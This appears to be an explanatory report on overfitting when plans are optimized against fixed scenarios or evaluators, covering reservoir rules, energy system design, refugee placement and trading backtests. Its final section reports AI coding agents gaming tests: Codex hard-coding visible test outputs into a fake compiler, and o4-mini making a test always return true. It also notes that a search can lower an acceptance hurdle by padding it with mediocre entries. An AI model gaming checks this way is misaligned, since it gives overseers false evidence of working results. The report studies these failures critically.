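Eker and Kwakkel found little difference between plans optimized on selected scenarios and plans optimized on random ones. After discarding plans that left the lake over its tipping point too often, they had 37 plans from the selected scenarios and 53 from the random ones, and re-scored them all on 1,000 scenarios. One plan from each group was in the better half on all four outcomes when scored by average result and consistency, and two from each group were when scored by maximum regret. The selected scenarios produced a slightly higher proportion of good plans, but only because that group had fewer plans. Eker and Kwakkel suggest that four random scenarios already covered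 the lake's possibilities reasonably well, but they tried only one random group of four, and another might have been worse.

Giudici and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of scenarios that still produces robust plans. Their algorithm picks a subset for the search, and they re-score the resulting plans against the full set. Searching with fewer scenarios saves computing time, but the full set includes the scenarios that guided the search, so the re-scoring isn't a completely independent test.

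### Training on climates where better rules would help most

Cohen and colleagues studied a much more realistic system, the reservoirs of northern California. Their release rules have 34 adjustable numbers, which set how cautiously operators read the snowmelt forecast, how far they may cut deliveries, and when in the year they may start refilling space reserved for floods. They searched for rules that perform well on average for flood control, water stored for the next year, flows to protect the river delta, water exports and hydropower.

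The 97 climate projections cover the rest of this century, and the experiment used the years 2070 to 2100. For each projection, Cohen and colleagues compared the existing rules with rules optimized for that one future, as if operators knew it in advance. The difference, which they call baseline regret, is the most that better rules could gain in that future. They then sorted the projections into three groups: 25 with high regret, 33 wet ones with low regret, and 39 dry ones with low regret. About half of each group went into training and the rest into testing. Using the three training groups alone, in pairs, and all together gave seven training sets.

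To score the resulting rules, they calculated how much of the possible improvement over the existing rules each set of plans captured in a test projection. A score of 1 means that the plans did as well as if they had known the future. The best training sets were:

| Test projections | Training sets that ranked highest |
|---|---|
| 12 with high regret | high-regret only (13 projections); all groups (50) |
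| 16 wet, low regret | high-regret plus wet (30) |
| 19 dry, low regret | dry only (20); high-regret plus dry (33) |
| All 47 | high-regret only and all groups beat every set without high-regret projections; most other comparisons were inconclusive |

Training on the 13 high-regret projections worked about as well as training on all 50, and better than training on 37 low-regret projections that covered a similar range of wet and dry conditions. It took about 40 percent as much computing time as using the full set, including the time spent identifying the high-regret projections. But when the test projections were all wet or all dry, a training set that included similar projections ranked highest. Planners can't rely on choosing such a set if they don't know whether the future will be wet or dry.

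The rules that carried over well held back more water in spring. This strategy makes sense outside the training set because, as the climate warms, snow melts earlier and can no longer store water into summer. The rules still reflected their training. Those trained on high-regret and dry projections cut deliveries more in dry years, while those trained on high-regret and wet projections kept more space free for floods in winter.

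Cohen and colleagues caution that the high-regret projections may have worked simply because they differed more from one another, mainly due to a few outliers. The study made 168 comparisons between training sets at the 5 percent significance level, so about eight would appear significant by chance if all the training sets were equally good. The broad pattern is too consistent to be explained by chance, but the individual rankings are less reliable.

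The 34 numbers could each take 60 values, which allows 60³⁴ different rules. If a plan either passed or failed each projection, the finite-list formula would require about 1,440 independent projections to rule out failure rates above 10 percent with 99 percent confidence. The study used between 13 and 50. Each projection contains about 30 years of weather, and the rules face similar decisions every year, so 13 projections provide much more information than 13 single tests would. Still, the theory offers no guarantee with so few projections, so the only reassurance comes from the re-scoring.

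That re-scoring has two weaknesses. The 97 projections come from 31 climate models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a training projection and a test projection may share a model or an emissions path. Before calculating the scores, they also dropped every rule that failed to beat the existing rules in all of the test projections. A planner choosing a rule today couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the test results. The scores therefore cover only the best rules the search found, and the town could do worse if it adopted a rule from the search without further checks.

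The study doesn't report the gap either. A test score below 1 means only that the rules did worse than rules tailored to that exact future, as any rules designed for many futures will. Cohen and colleagues do warn that rare extreme events create a risk of overfitting, because a small training set contains few of them.

### A flood the search never saw

Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies*, measured how such an event affects an optimized rule. Reservoirs in California have to keep some space empty in winter to catch floods, which wastes water in years when no flood comes. Taylor and colleagues tried to store more water by using weather forecasts to time releases just before a flood.

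Their rule has three adjustable numbers for each of 14 reservoirs. Every day it counts how many of 40 forecasts of the next 14 days show the reservoir exceeding its winter storage limit if no water is released. Two of the numbers set how many forecasts can exceed the limit before the rule releases water, and the third raises the limit.

The search scored rules by average storage as a fraction of capacity, minus one point for each day a reservoir released more than the safe limit, which depends mainly on the levees downstream. Since a reservoir can earn at most one point for storage, extra water could never make up for a day over the limit. An evolutionary algorithm tried about 30,000 sets of numbers in each of ten runs. When the search used the whole record from 2013 to 2023, the best rules raised storage by an average of 8.1 percent of capacity and never exceeded the safe limit.

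Taylor and colleagues then used cross-validation. They left out one year, optimized the rules on the other nine, tested them in the missing year, and repeated this for all ten years. Now three reservoirs exceeded the limit, on 20 days in total:

| | Rules optimized on all ten years | Rules tested in the year left out |
|---|---|---|
| Days over the safe limit | 0 | 20 |
| Where and when | – | Pine Flat, 12 days in 2017; Pardee, 7 days in 2017; Exchequer, 1 day in 2023 |
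| Average storage | 8.1% of capacity above existing rules | within 2% of the full-record rules at 13 reservoirs, 5.7% different at Pine Flat |

This is a large drop under the search's scoring. The 14 reservoirs can earn at most 14 points for storage, and 20 days over the limit subtract 20 points, so a positive total falls to −6 or lower. But those 20 days are only about 0.04 percent of the days simulated across all the reservoirs, so an average that penalized them less heavily would barely have changed.

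The existing rules never exceeded the limit in the same simulator, even in 2017, so a harder test can't explain the fall. This comparison slightly favors the existing rules, since Taylor and colleagues raised the safe limit wherever real operators had released more than that in the past. The optimized rules failed because they had no safety margin left. To store as much water as possible, the search had chosen the most aggressive settings that the floods in its nine years allowed. At Pardee, one flood in mid-February 2017 nearly filled the reservoir and another followed two weeks later. The nine years had included no two large floods so close together, and the optimized rules couldn't empty the reservoir fast enough.

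The town's optimizer used up its margin in the same way when it searched a single reference scenario. The nine years of daily records contained only a few events useful for this purpose. The rules with 2017 in their search set do better only because they were optimized on that flood. If the climate stayed the same and every year were independent, the next ten years would have an even chance of bringing a larger flood than any in the last ten. The largest inflow at Oroville, one of the biggest reservoirs, was an event expected about once in 33 years.

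Taylor and colleagues found a remedy that uses river flow records, which go back to 1994, instead of more forecasts, which don't go back that far. They compared the largest three-day inflow in each search set with the largest from 1994 to 2013. If the inflow from 1994 to 2013 was larger, they lowered the maximum storage limit the search could choose. With this restriction, no reservoir exceeded the safe limit in any year left out of the search set, and average storage fell by only 4 percent.

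The restriction is a good example of using knowledge from outside the search set to limit a search. But Taylor and colleagues designed it after seeing which rules had failed, then tested it on the same ten years, so those years were no longer an entirely fresh test. The restriction has an obvious physical reason, which makes a lucky fit less likely, and someone could check it on reservoirs elsewhere.

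The ten runs of the search also produced different rules for operating the reservoirs. Their total scores were within 1 percent of the best, but some rules raised the storage limit a lot and released water cautiously, while others did the opposite. The scores can't show which approach would do better in an unfamiliar flood. Taylor and colleagues expect operators to prefer a lower storage limit because it departs less from current practice. Staying close to current practice is also a reasonable way to break a tie when overfitting is a concern, because there is more evidence that the simulator is accurate there.

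### Picking and averaging several plans

Cross-validation can also help choose a plan. Earlier studies had found that optimized reservoir release rules tend to overfit to the sequence of floods and droughts in the historical record. Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020) then tried using cross-validation to choose a plan for Folsom Reservoir, near Sacramento, in *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross‐Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting*.

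Brodeur and colleagues' rules are decision trees, which decide on water releases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether storage is below some level. A search can add questions until the tree responds to individual storms in the record. To counter this, they generated alternative histories by cutting up the daily flows from 1982 to 2016 and reassembling them, guided by a reconstruction of the river's yearly flows since the year 900. According to their *Data Repository for 'Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting'* (2020), they optimized 30 trees on the true history and 30 more, each on a different alternative history.

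In one approach, they selected the tree that scored best on flows that hadn't guided its search. In the other, they combined the decisions of several trees, a method called bootstrap aggregation, or bagging. Odd responses to particular storms mostly differ between trees, so they tend to cancel out, while responses that all the trees share remain. If the odd responses were independent and similar in size, averaging 30 trees would reduce them to about a fifth. In practice they aren't independent, because all the alternative histories reuse the same 35 years of daily flows.

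For the final test, Brodeur and colleagues built 30 more sequences from the years 1923 to 1981. Selecting trees by their scores on flows not used to optimize them, and combining the trees in certain ways, improved both water supply and flood control over the usual approach, for the same amount of computing. Averaging may fail in part because the average of two good plans can be a bad plan. If one tree releases water well before a storm and another waits until it passes, a compromise might release too little beforehand and too much during the storm.

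The separate final test matters because picking the best of 30 trees by validation score reintroduces the optimizer's curse. If the trees were equally good and their validation scores had independent errors, the winner's score would be about two standard deviations too high. Only the flows from 1923 to 1981 were used in neither the search nor the choice of tree. Even these weren't fully independent of the training data, since the same reconstruction of yearly flows guided both. To see how much the order of wet and dry years mattered, the researchers also made versions of the test that rearranged the reconstruction in blocks of one, two and three years.

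### Power systems designed for one weather year

Electricity system planners face a similar choice when they decide how many wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and backup plants to build. Simulating a whole continent hour by hour takes a lot of computation, so many studies optimize the design for a single year's weather. Such a design has just enough capacity to get through that year's worst shortage.

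Suppose an island builds exactly enough backup power for the worst hour in its N years of weather data. If every year is independent and the climate is steady, the worst hour of all the past and future years is equally likely to fall in any of them. The chance that at least one of the next 30 years brings a worse hour is therefore:

30 / (30 + N)

The chance of some shortage, which might last an hour or a week, is 97 percent with one year of data, 75 percent with ten years, and still 33 percent with 62 years. Real systems are more complicated because the worst weather depends on the design. An island with large batteries might cope with a cold evening but not with two windless weeks, whereas one with little storage might have trouble on any still night.

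In *Designing a sector-coupled European energy system robust to 60 years of historical weather data*, Gøtske, Andresen and colleagues (2024) optimized a model of a European energy system with no net carbon emissions separately for each of 62 weather years. They then fixed each design and simulated its operation in all 62 years, which tested it on the 61 years it wasn't optimized for.

Total costs varied by about ±10 percent depending on the design year. Spending more didn't reliably improve security, and the most expensive design had the lowest net emissions but wasn't the best at meeting demand. Designs based on years that combined several kinds of difficult weather were more robust and more cost-effective. Cohen and colleagues similarly found for reservoirs that the type of difficulty in the search scenario mattered. A year that is only expensive may leave other weaknesses untested.

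Adding fuel-burning backup plants made the designs more robust at low cost. The plants ran so rarely that average emissions stayed below 1 percent of their 1990 level. An optimizer working on a single mild year would leave them out, because they add to the cost and do nothing in that year. Like the reservoirs' empty space, they are useful only in conditions outside the search set.

### The same simulator for the search and the test

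All of these studies re-score plans in the simulator that guided the search, so they can't measure how much of a plan's shortfall comes from errors in the simulator. The held-out lakes follow the same pollution equation as the lakes used in the search. In the California study, one model of snow and runoff converts all 97 climate projections into river flows, so any error in that model affects the training and test projections alike.

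In February 2017, the spillway at Oroville Dam failed during the largest flood in the forecast study's period. Taylor and colleagues' simulator doesn't include the failure, so a rule that relied on a fully working spillway that month would score well whether 2017 was in the search set or left out. In the simulation, rules that use forecasts begin releasing water earlier and avoid the highest releases, which would probably have helped in the actual flood.

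Their simulator also lets each reservoir change its releases from one day to the next by as much as it ever did during the study period. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may not match the physical equipment or current rules. An optimizer could come to rely on the largest change whenever a flood approaches, even though real operators might have made it only once, in an emergency. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal this problem, because the same assumption applies in every year.

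Energy models often have a comparable flaw, because they schedule storage with the whole year's weather already known, even when they test a design in a new year. A real operator who doesn't know that a windless fortnight is coming may have empty batteries when it starts. Testing a design in 62 weather years would then overstate its security in every year.

These searches were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Eker and Kwakkel's algorithm tried 10,000 plans per scenario, and Cohen and colleagues' tried 50,000 in each of three runs. The algorithms recombined numbers based on the scores, using no knowledge of reservoirs or the simulator. An AI agent could read the California simulator's public code and the climate projections, and look for rules that exploit both.

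Researchers also deliberately limited the flexibility of the plans. Taylor and colleagues described the tolerated risk with a straight line instead of a separate number for each of the 14 forecast days, partly to reduce overfitting. Cohen and colleagues suggest that neural networks might produce better release rules but warn that the extra flexibility could make overfitting worse. The 20 days over the safe limit came from rules with only three numbers per reservoir. A more flexible plan could fit the record more closely, but a better planner might also recognize that the next flood could be larger than any on record and leave more reservoir space for it.

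None of these experiments varied the search effort while holding everything else fixed. The lake model would be a good place to start because it takes little computation. A researcher could run the 50-scenario search and record the best plans' scores on both the 50 scenarios and the 10,000 after 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million evaluations. Repeating this with several different sets of 50 would show whether the gap between the two scores keeps growing with effort, and whether the overly aggressive ten-year rules resulted from one unlucky set.

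## Simulations in which the true gain is zero

Researchers can measure how much a flawed evaluator inflates a plan's score by building a simulation in which no plan can beat chance. They then run the usual search and evaluation. Because the true gain is zero, any gain they measure is false, and its size shows how much the method can inflate a score.

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin ran such a simulation for refugee resettlement in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. "Winner's curse" is another name for the optimizer's curse.

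### A placement problem with nothing to gain

US agencies assign arriving refugees to cities and record who has a job after 90 days. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed choosing the cities by computer. They trained a model on past placements to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each city from details such as age, education and country of origin. An optimization program then picked the placements with the highest predicted employment that fit within each city's capacity.

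The plan is the list of which refugee goes to which city, and the evaluator is the prediction model. Nobody can observe how a refugee who went to one city would have done in another, so Bansak's team filled in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions. Their study and a similar one by Narges Ahani and colleagues estimated that employment would rise by 22 to 75 percent. These are relative increases, so a rise in the employment rate from 34 to 51 percent counts as 50 percent.

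Bastani and colleagues simulated 33,000 past refugees, 1,000 new arrivals and 43 cities, in proportions taken from the 2018 study. Each person and each city has a score, and a person's chance of a job is the average of their own score and their city's. For example, if two refugees have scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and two cities have scores of 0.5 and 0.1, sending the first refugee to the better city gives job chances of 55 and 15 percent. Swapping them gives 35 percent each. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way, so when every city is full, every placement produces the same expected number of jobs. Matching can only help if some people do especially well in particular cities, and the simulation includes no such effect.

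The researchers trained a model, optimized the placements of the new arrivals, scored them with the same model, and repeated this 250 times. With boosted decision trees, the kind of model Bansak's team had used, the estimated gain was around 60 percent. A penalized regression and a random forest gave smaller false gains. Other versions of the simulation reversed that ranking, so it does not establish which model is safest.

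Using 1,000 arrivals that were new to the model didn't prevent a false gain, because the same model both chose their cities and scored the result. Retraining the model on resampled versions of the past records, as Ahani's team had done, didn't reliably remove the false gain either. With retraining, the regression's false gain grew, the trees' shrank but stayed large, and the random forest's mostly disappeared. In other simulations, though, the random forest's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

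One method, inverse probability weighting, gave the right answer on average. It uses no model. It uses only the refugees whom chance had already sent to the city that the algorithm picks for them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. If the 43 cities were equally large, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would qualify. If a third of those had jobs, the estimated employment rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to confirm or rule out most realistic gains.

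### Why a second sample doesn't help

A common precaution is to split the records and fit one model to choose the plan and another to score it. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples in which this fails. The simpler one uses an abstract quantity between 0 and 1, which could represent how full a town keeps its reservoir.

Suppose the benefit rises linearly from 0 points when the reservoir is empty to 100 points when it is 99 percent full. Above that level the dam starts to overflow, and the benefit falls linearly to 0 when the reservoir is full. The planner has unlimited, error-free records from reservoirs that operators kept at random levels.

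1. The planner fits a straight line through zero to the records. Its slope works out at 99.5 points.
2. The planner checks the line's accuracy. Its typical error is about 6 points out of 100, and almost all of that comes from the 1 percent of reservoirs that were more than 99 percent full.
3. The optimizer picks the level where the line is highest, which is completely full. The predicted benefit is 99.5 points and the true benefit is 0.
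4. The planner splits the records in half and fits a second line to the unused half. With unlimited records, this line is identical to the first and also predicts 99.5.

A second sample removes errors that differ from one sample to another. The error here is the same in every sample because it comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The optimizer picks the point where the line is most wrong, and the line fitted to the second sample is equally wrong there. Looking only at the reservoirs kept completely full would have revealed the error, since the records show that they got no benefit.

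Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because, when a plan has a single adjustable number, a model has few ways to be badly wrong and still accurate on average. With 43 cities and many kinds of refugee, a model can be badly wrong about many rare combinations without losing much average accuracy.

The other example uses a model that could represent the truth exactly. Suppose schooling improves a refugee's prospects equally in cities A and B, but the agency has sent almost everyone to B. The records then barely distinguish between schooling helping everywhere and schooling helping only in B. Regularization, a standard penalty that keeps a model from making wild estimates, leads the model to split the effect evenly between these two explanations. The optimizer therefore sends people with more schooling to B and the rest to A. The predicted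 gain is about a fifth of the effect of one standard deviation of schooling, and the true gain is zero. A second model trained on new records splits the effect in the same way. If the share of people sent to A stayed fixed, enough records would eventually correct the error. In the proof, that share shrinks as the records accumulate, so the error persists.

### How common the method is

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal for this kind of work, to find out how many researchers evaluate plans this way. A keyword search found 875 papers, and the AI model GPT-5.2 narrowed these to 111 from their titles and abstracts. The team read those and kept the 55 that fitted a model to data, used it to optimize a decision and reported an improvement.

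Of the 55 papers, 53 estimated the improvement with a model, and 35 used exactly the same model that had produced the plan. Four trained a separate evaluation model on separate data, but the reservoir example shows that this is not enough. To defend their estimates, 25 papers cited the model's accuracy and 19 cited its stability, but the models in both constructed examples are also accurate and stable. Nine papers gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the effect of the optimization.

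The survey shows how many papers used an unreliable method, but not how many of the 53 plans were worthless. The number could be 10 or 40, because the method can make worthless plans look good. The simulation shows that a worthless plan can appear to raise employment by 60 percent, but it can't show how often real plans are worthless, because its designers set the true gain to zero. The survey's sample also comes from one journal and includes only papers whose abstracts claimed an improvement.

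### The refugee gains without a model

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both refugee-matching teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded by re-estimating their gains with methods that don't depend on the model being right. They used records from a large resettlement agency, and tried ten combinations of data, placement method and assumptions. Six of these take the odds of each past placement directly from how many people each city received:

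| Set-up | Gain according to the model | Gain without a model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models and placements from 2018 | 13.2 points | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| The same, small cities pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Newer models, everyone placed at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| The same, small cities pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| Newer models, refugees placed as they arrive | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |
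| The same, small cities pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) |

The observed employment rate was about 34 percent, so the original gain of 13.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 39 percent. In the other four set-ups, which estimate the placement odds from refugees' characteristics, the model-free gains ranged from 8.3 to 20.7 percentage points, and every interval excluded zero.

All ten model-free estimates are positive, and they average 11.7 points, slightly more than the model's 9.6. If the optimizer's curse had inflated the original results, the model's figures should have been clearly higher than the model-free ones. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization made their models understate the differences between cities. An optimizer can still find good placements with such a model, and the true gain may then exceed the predicted one.

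The estimates are also imprecise. Four of the ten model-free intervals include zero, and the ten are not independent because they reuse two groups of refugees whose arrival dates overlap by nine months. With newer models and everyone placed at once, the model-free gain in the table is about half the model's figure, and about a fifth of it when small cities are pooled. The two figures are nearly equal (8.3 points against 8.4) in the version that estimates the placement odds from refugees' characteristics. All three intervals include the model's figure. All the estimates assume that past placements were effectively random, an assumption the researchers base on their own checks and on conversations with the agency.

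The two papers are compatible. Bastani and colleagues state that their simulation doesn't prove the refugee placements are ineffective. The evidence favors a real gain, but the original method would have reported one even if there were none. They consider medium-sized datasets the most dangerous, because these have enough records to make a model look accurate but too few for a model-free check to show otherwise.

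### Forty-five worthless trading strategies

Investors have faced the same problem for longer, because anyone can test a trading rule on old prices. Such a test is called a backtest. Its usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how many worthless strategies a researcher can try before one looks good.

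A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Its measured yearly ratio over y years of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. The best of N independent worthless strategies therefore has an expected ratio of about:

(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With 45 strategies, the part in square brackets is 2.24. The square root of five is also 2.24, so the best of 45 worthless strategies tested on five years of data has an expected ratio of 1, which many investors would find attractive.

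Bailey and colleagues write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find such a strategy. Their formula doesn't support that, because it gives an average of 1 for the best ratio among 45 worthless strategies. The chance that at least one of them reaches 1 is only about 44 percent, and it takes about 235 strategies to raise it to 95 percent. The formula is also an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 48 strategies instead of 45.

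With seven strategies, two years of data are enough to keep the expected best ratio at 1. A thousand strategies need between 10 and 11 years. A million, which a fast computer can test in an afternoon, need about 24.

Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, which differed in the day to buy, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that did not account for the search gave a probability below 1 percent that the rule was worthless. The best of 8,800 independent strategies should have reached about 1.9, but many of the versions were nearly identical, and 1.27 is typical of the best of roughly a hundred independent strategies.

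In simulated price series from *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), the best of 25 candidate predictors had an average test statistic of 2.3 on the data used to choose it, and the best of 200 had 3.0. On later data, both fell to about 0.8, the average size of this statistic when a predictor has no real predictive power.

Choosing the best past performer can be worse than choosing at random. If a series tends to return to a long-run level, a strategy that did unusually well in the first half of the record did so partly because of a swing that later reverses. In Bailey and colleagues' simulations of such series, the strategies with the highest ratios in the first half did worst in the second.

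### The probability of backtest overfitting

The 45-strategy limit assumes independent strategies, which researchers rarely have. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014), Bailey and colleagues propose a calculation that works directly from the results of every strategy tried:

1. Make a table with one column per strategy and one row per day, containing each strategy's profit or loss.
2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks. With four years of data, each block is a quarter of a year.
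3. Choose eight blocks as the search half and use the other eight as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the strategy with the best score in the search half and see where it ranks among all the strategies in the test half.
5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the winner ranks in the lower half.

If every strategy is worthless, the winner is equally likely to rank above or below the middle, so the result averages 50 percent. The researchers got about 4 percent for a real investment strategy and 74 percent for a badly overfitted one. They mention 5 percent as a customary limit.

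The town's manager could use the same calculation without any new climates. She would need a table showing how every rule she tried performed in each climate, with the climates sorted into 16 groups. The table has to include the rules that failed, because leaving them out hides how many rules the best one was chosen from. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies the calculation to strategies that an AI model proposes, and builds the table automatically from the search log so that no attempt is left out.

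If the town tries ten equally good rules, the probability of overfitting will be about 50 percent, even though any of the ten would serve the town well. The probability can also be low when all the strategies are bad, because the winner may rank high in every split and still lose money. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) adds that the test halves are highly correlated because they reuse the same data, so 12,870 splits carry far less information than 12,870 independent tests.

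The calculation also covers only the final choice among finished candidates, so it is least reliable for the kind of search that overfits most, such as an evolutionary algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm creates its later rules from scores in all the climates, so it has already fitted them to both halves of every split. Those rules will tend to do well in both halves, and the calculated probability will be too low.

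### Tests of the corrections

Another correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the one expected from the best of N worthless strategies. This threshold can be very high. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study with 545 trials and 139 test days, it was 0.26 per day, or about 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came close to it.

Analysts normally apply this correction after the search ends. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, built it into searches in which an AI model proposes, tests and revises trading strategies. After each attempt, the program recalculates the hurdle from the number of attempts so far and the spread of their scores, and accepts a strategy only if it clears the hurdle.

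A planner could exploit this to get its favorite strategy accepted by submitting mediocre ones alongside it. Adding a mediocre strategy increases the number of attempts, which raises the hurdle slightly, but it also reduces the spread of the scores, which lowers the hurdle more. After 100 attempts, adding 50 strategies with exactly average scores would lower the hurdle by about 14 percent. Gençay found that two defenses worked in a controlled test, a minimum value for the spread and a hurdle that can never fall.

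Of 37 searches with the correction, 36 accepted no strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. In every group, the range of plausible results for the selected strategies on later data included zero. The correction changed what the searches reported but not the quality of what they found. These were real markets, so nobody knows whether any strategy had a small true gain. A hundred attempts also behaved like only six to eight independent ones, so a threshold based on the full count may be too strict.

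A correction that rejected everything would have done almost as well in that experiment. Testing whether a correction can recognize a good strategy requires a world that contains some. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, simulated 40 strategies, five of which had a true gain, and compared a plain search for the best past performer with a search that also had to pass four checks, including the deflated Sharpe ratio. Each row covers 400 simulations:

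| True yearly gain of the five good strategies | Plain search: share of adopted strategies that were worthless | With checks: share of simulations that adopted anything | With checks: share of adopted strategies that were worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 20% | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 40% | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 81% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The checks helped most when the true gain was 20 percent. With them, a strategy was adopted in about 19 simulations, and all 19 strategies were good. If 24 percent of adoptions had been worthless, as in the plain search, a result like this would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But the checks also led to a good strategy being missed in most simulations. When the true gain was 10 percent, a strategy was adopted in only about seven simulations, which is too few to judge the checks. When it was 40 percent, the plain search was almost always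 right, so the checks mainly caused good strategies to be missed.

Zheng also found a serious error in an early version of the checks, which used each strategy's total return instead of its return relative to the market. The market's swings hid the differences between strategies, so the checks rejected every strategy, including the good ones. Only the planted strategies made the error visible, because on real data the same result would have looked like a careful test finding nothing worth adopting.

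Combining corrections doesn't guarantee a useful result. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) merges several into a single grade, the MinervaScore, calibrated on about 359,000 backtests. Zheng notes that the grade had almost no correlation (0.013) with later performance in its own preregistered test on real markets.

All of these methods also assume that the backtest computes its results correctly. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple attempts and still get a materially different Sharpe ratio when another program runs the same backtest. Scoring the finished plan in a second, independently written simulator would reveal such differences, but not errors that both simulators share.

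## Experiments with AI systems that search against a fixed test

Unlike the algorithms that tuned reservoir rules, an AI agent can read the evaluator's code, find what it doesn't check, and write a plan of any length. In the experiments run in 2025 and 2026, the plan is usually a computer program, and the scenarios are tests, recorded workloads or games.

### Programs that pass every visible test

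*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which it could run after every change. A hidden set, averaging 93 tests, scored only the finished program.

The visible tests check one feature at a time. In the database task, for example, separate tests cover joining two tables and grouping results, while a hidden test combines both in a single query. According to the specification, users will combine features, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. A reference program for each task passes both sets.

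The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several models. An outer loop selected which version of a program the agent should develop next. Over about 2,000 runs, every model reached nearly 100 percent on the visible tests, but the hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden scores with all three outer loops in the study.

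The gap widened with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap rises with size, and that the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The abstract gives this growth as 28 points without specifying the percentile. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

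In the most extreme case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each input in that table, so it passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A water rule that recognizes each of the town's 50 published climates would work the same way.

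Earlier in that run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The outer loop discarded this much better plan because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

### Gaming or difficulty

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. But a program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because the task is hard. Suppose every feature works alone but has a 5 percent chance of failing when combined with others. A hidden test that combines five features then passes 77 percent of the time, and one that combines ten passes 60 percent. Even a programmer who wasn't gaming the tests would then have a gap of 23 or 40 points. The gap would also grow with program size, because larger programs have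 more features to combine.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model can pass the test with a wrong answer only by cheating. The model gets a few numbers, such as 3, 7 and 8, and a target, such as 29, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number once (3 × 7 + 8). It can edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. The test checks the answer completely, so an honest mistake fails. A run counts as reward hacking if the test passes but the answer is wrong for the original problem, which can happen only if the model changed the numbers, the target or the test.

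The same rule would not isolate cheating in SpecBench, because its visible tests check only part of what the specification requires. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the finished programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more programs had features that failed in unusual cases or worked only on their own. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find the columns that its joining code had produced. They say this failure was not deliberate.

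They also expanded the visible set with tests that combine features, while keeping the hidden set the same. If the agents had merely lacked a reason to make features work together, this should have closed the gap. For the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is one failed test out of the 11 hidden tests. For the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from difficulty on some tasks and from missing information on others.

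The study lacks a useful control, a group of agents given only the specification and no tests to run. If that group scored higher on the hidden tests, working against the visible tests would have made the programs worse. If it scored lower, the visible tests would have helped, and the only harm would be an inflated score.

Hard problems can also lead a system to game its test. Khalifa and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve thousands of their puzzles and found that it sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer, for instance by making the test always return "true". About 1.2 percent of the runs that passed the test were cheats. The same planner might therefore solve an easy problem legitimately but cheat on a hard one, where it can't find a good plan.

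A test suite can also mislead people who supervise an AI closely. Anthropic's Claude wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human direction. The compiler's developers checked it against a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, and it eventually handled all of them correctly. On SpecBench's compiler task, which nobody had used to develop it, the compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones.

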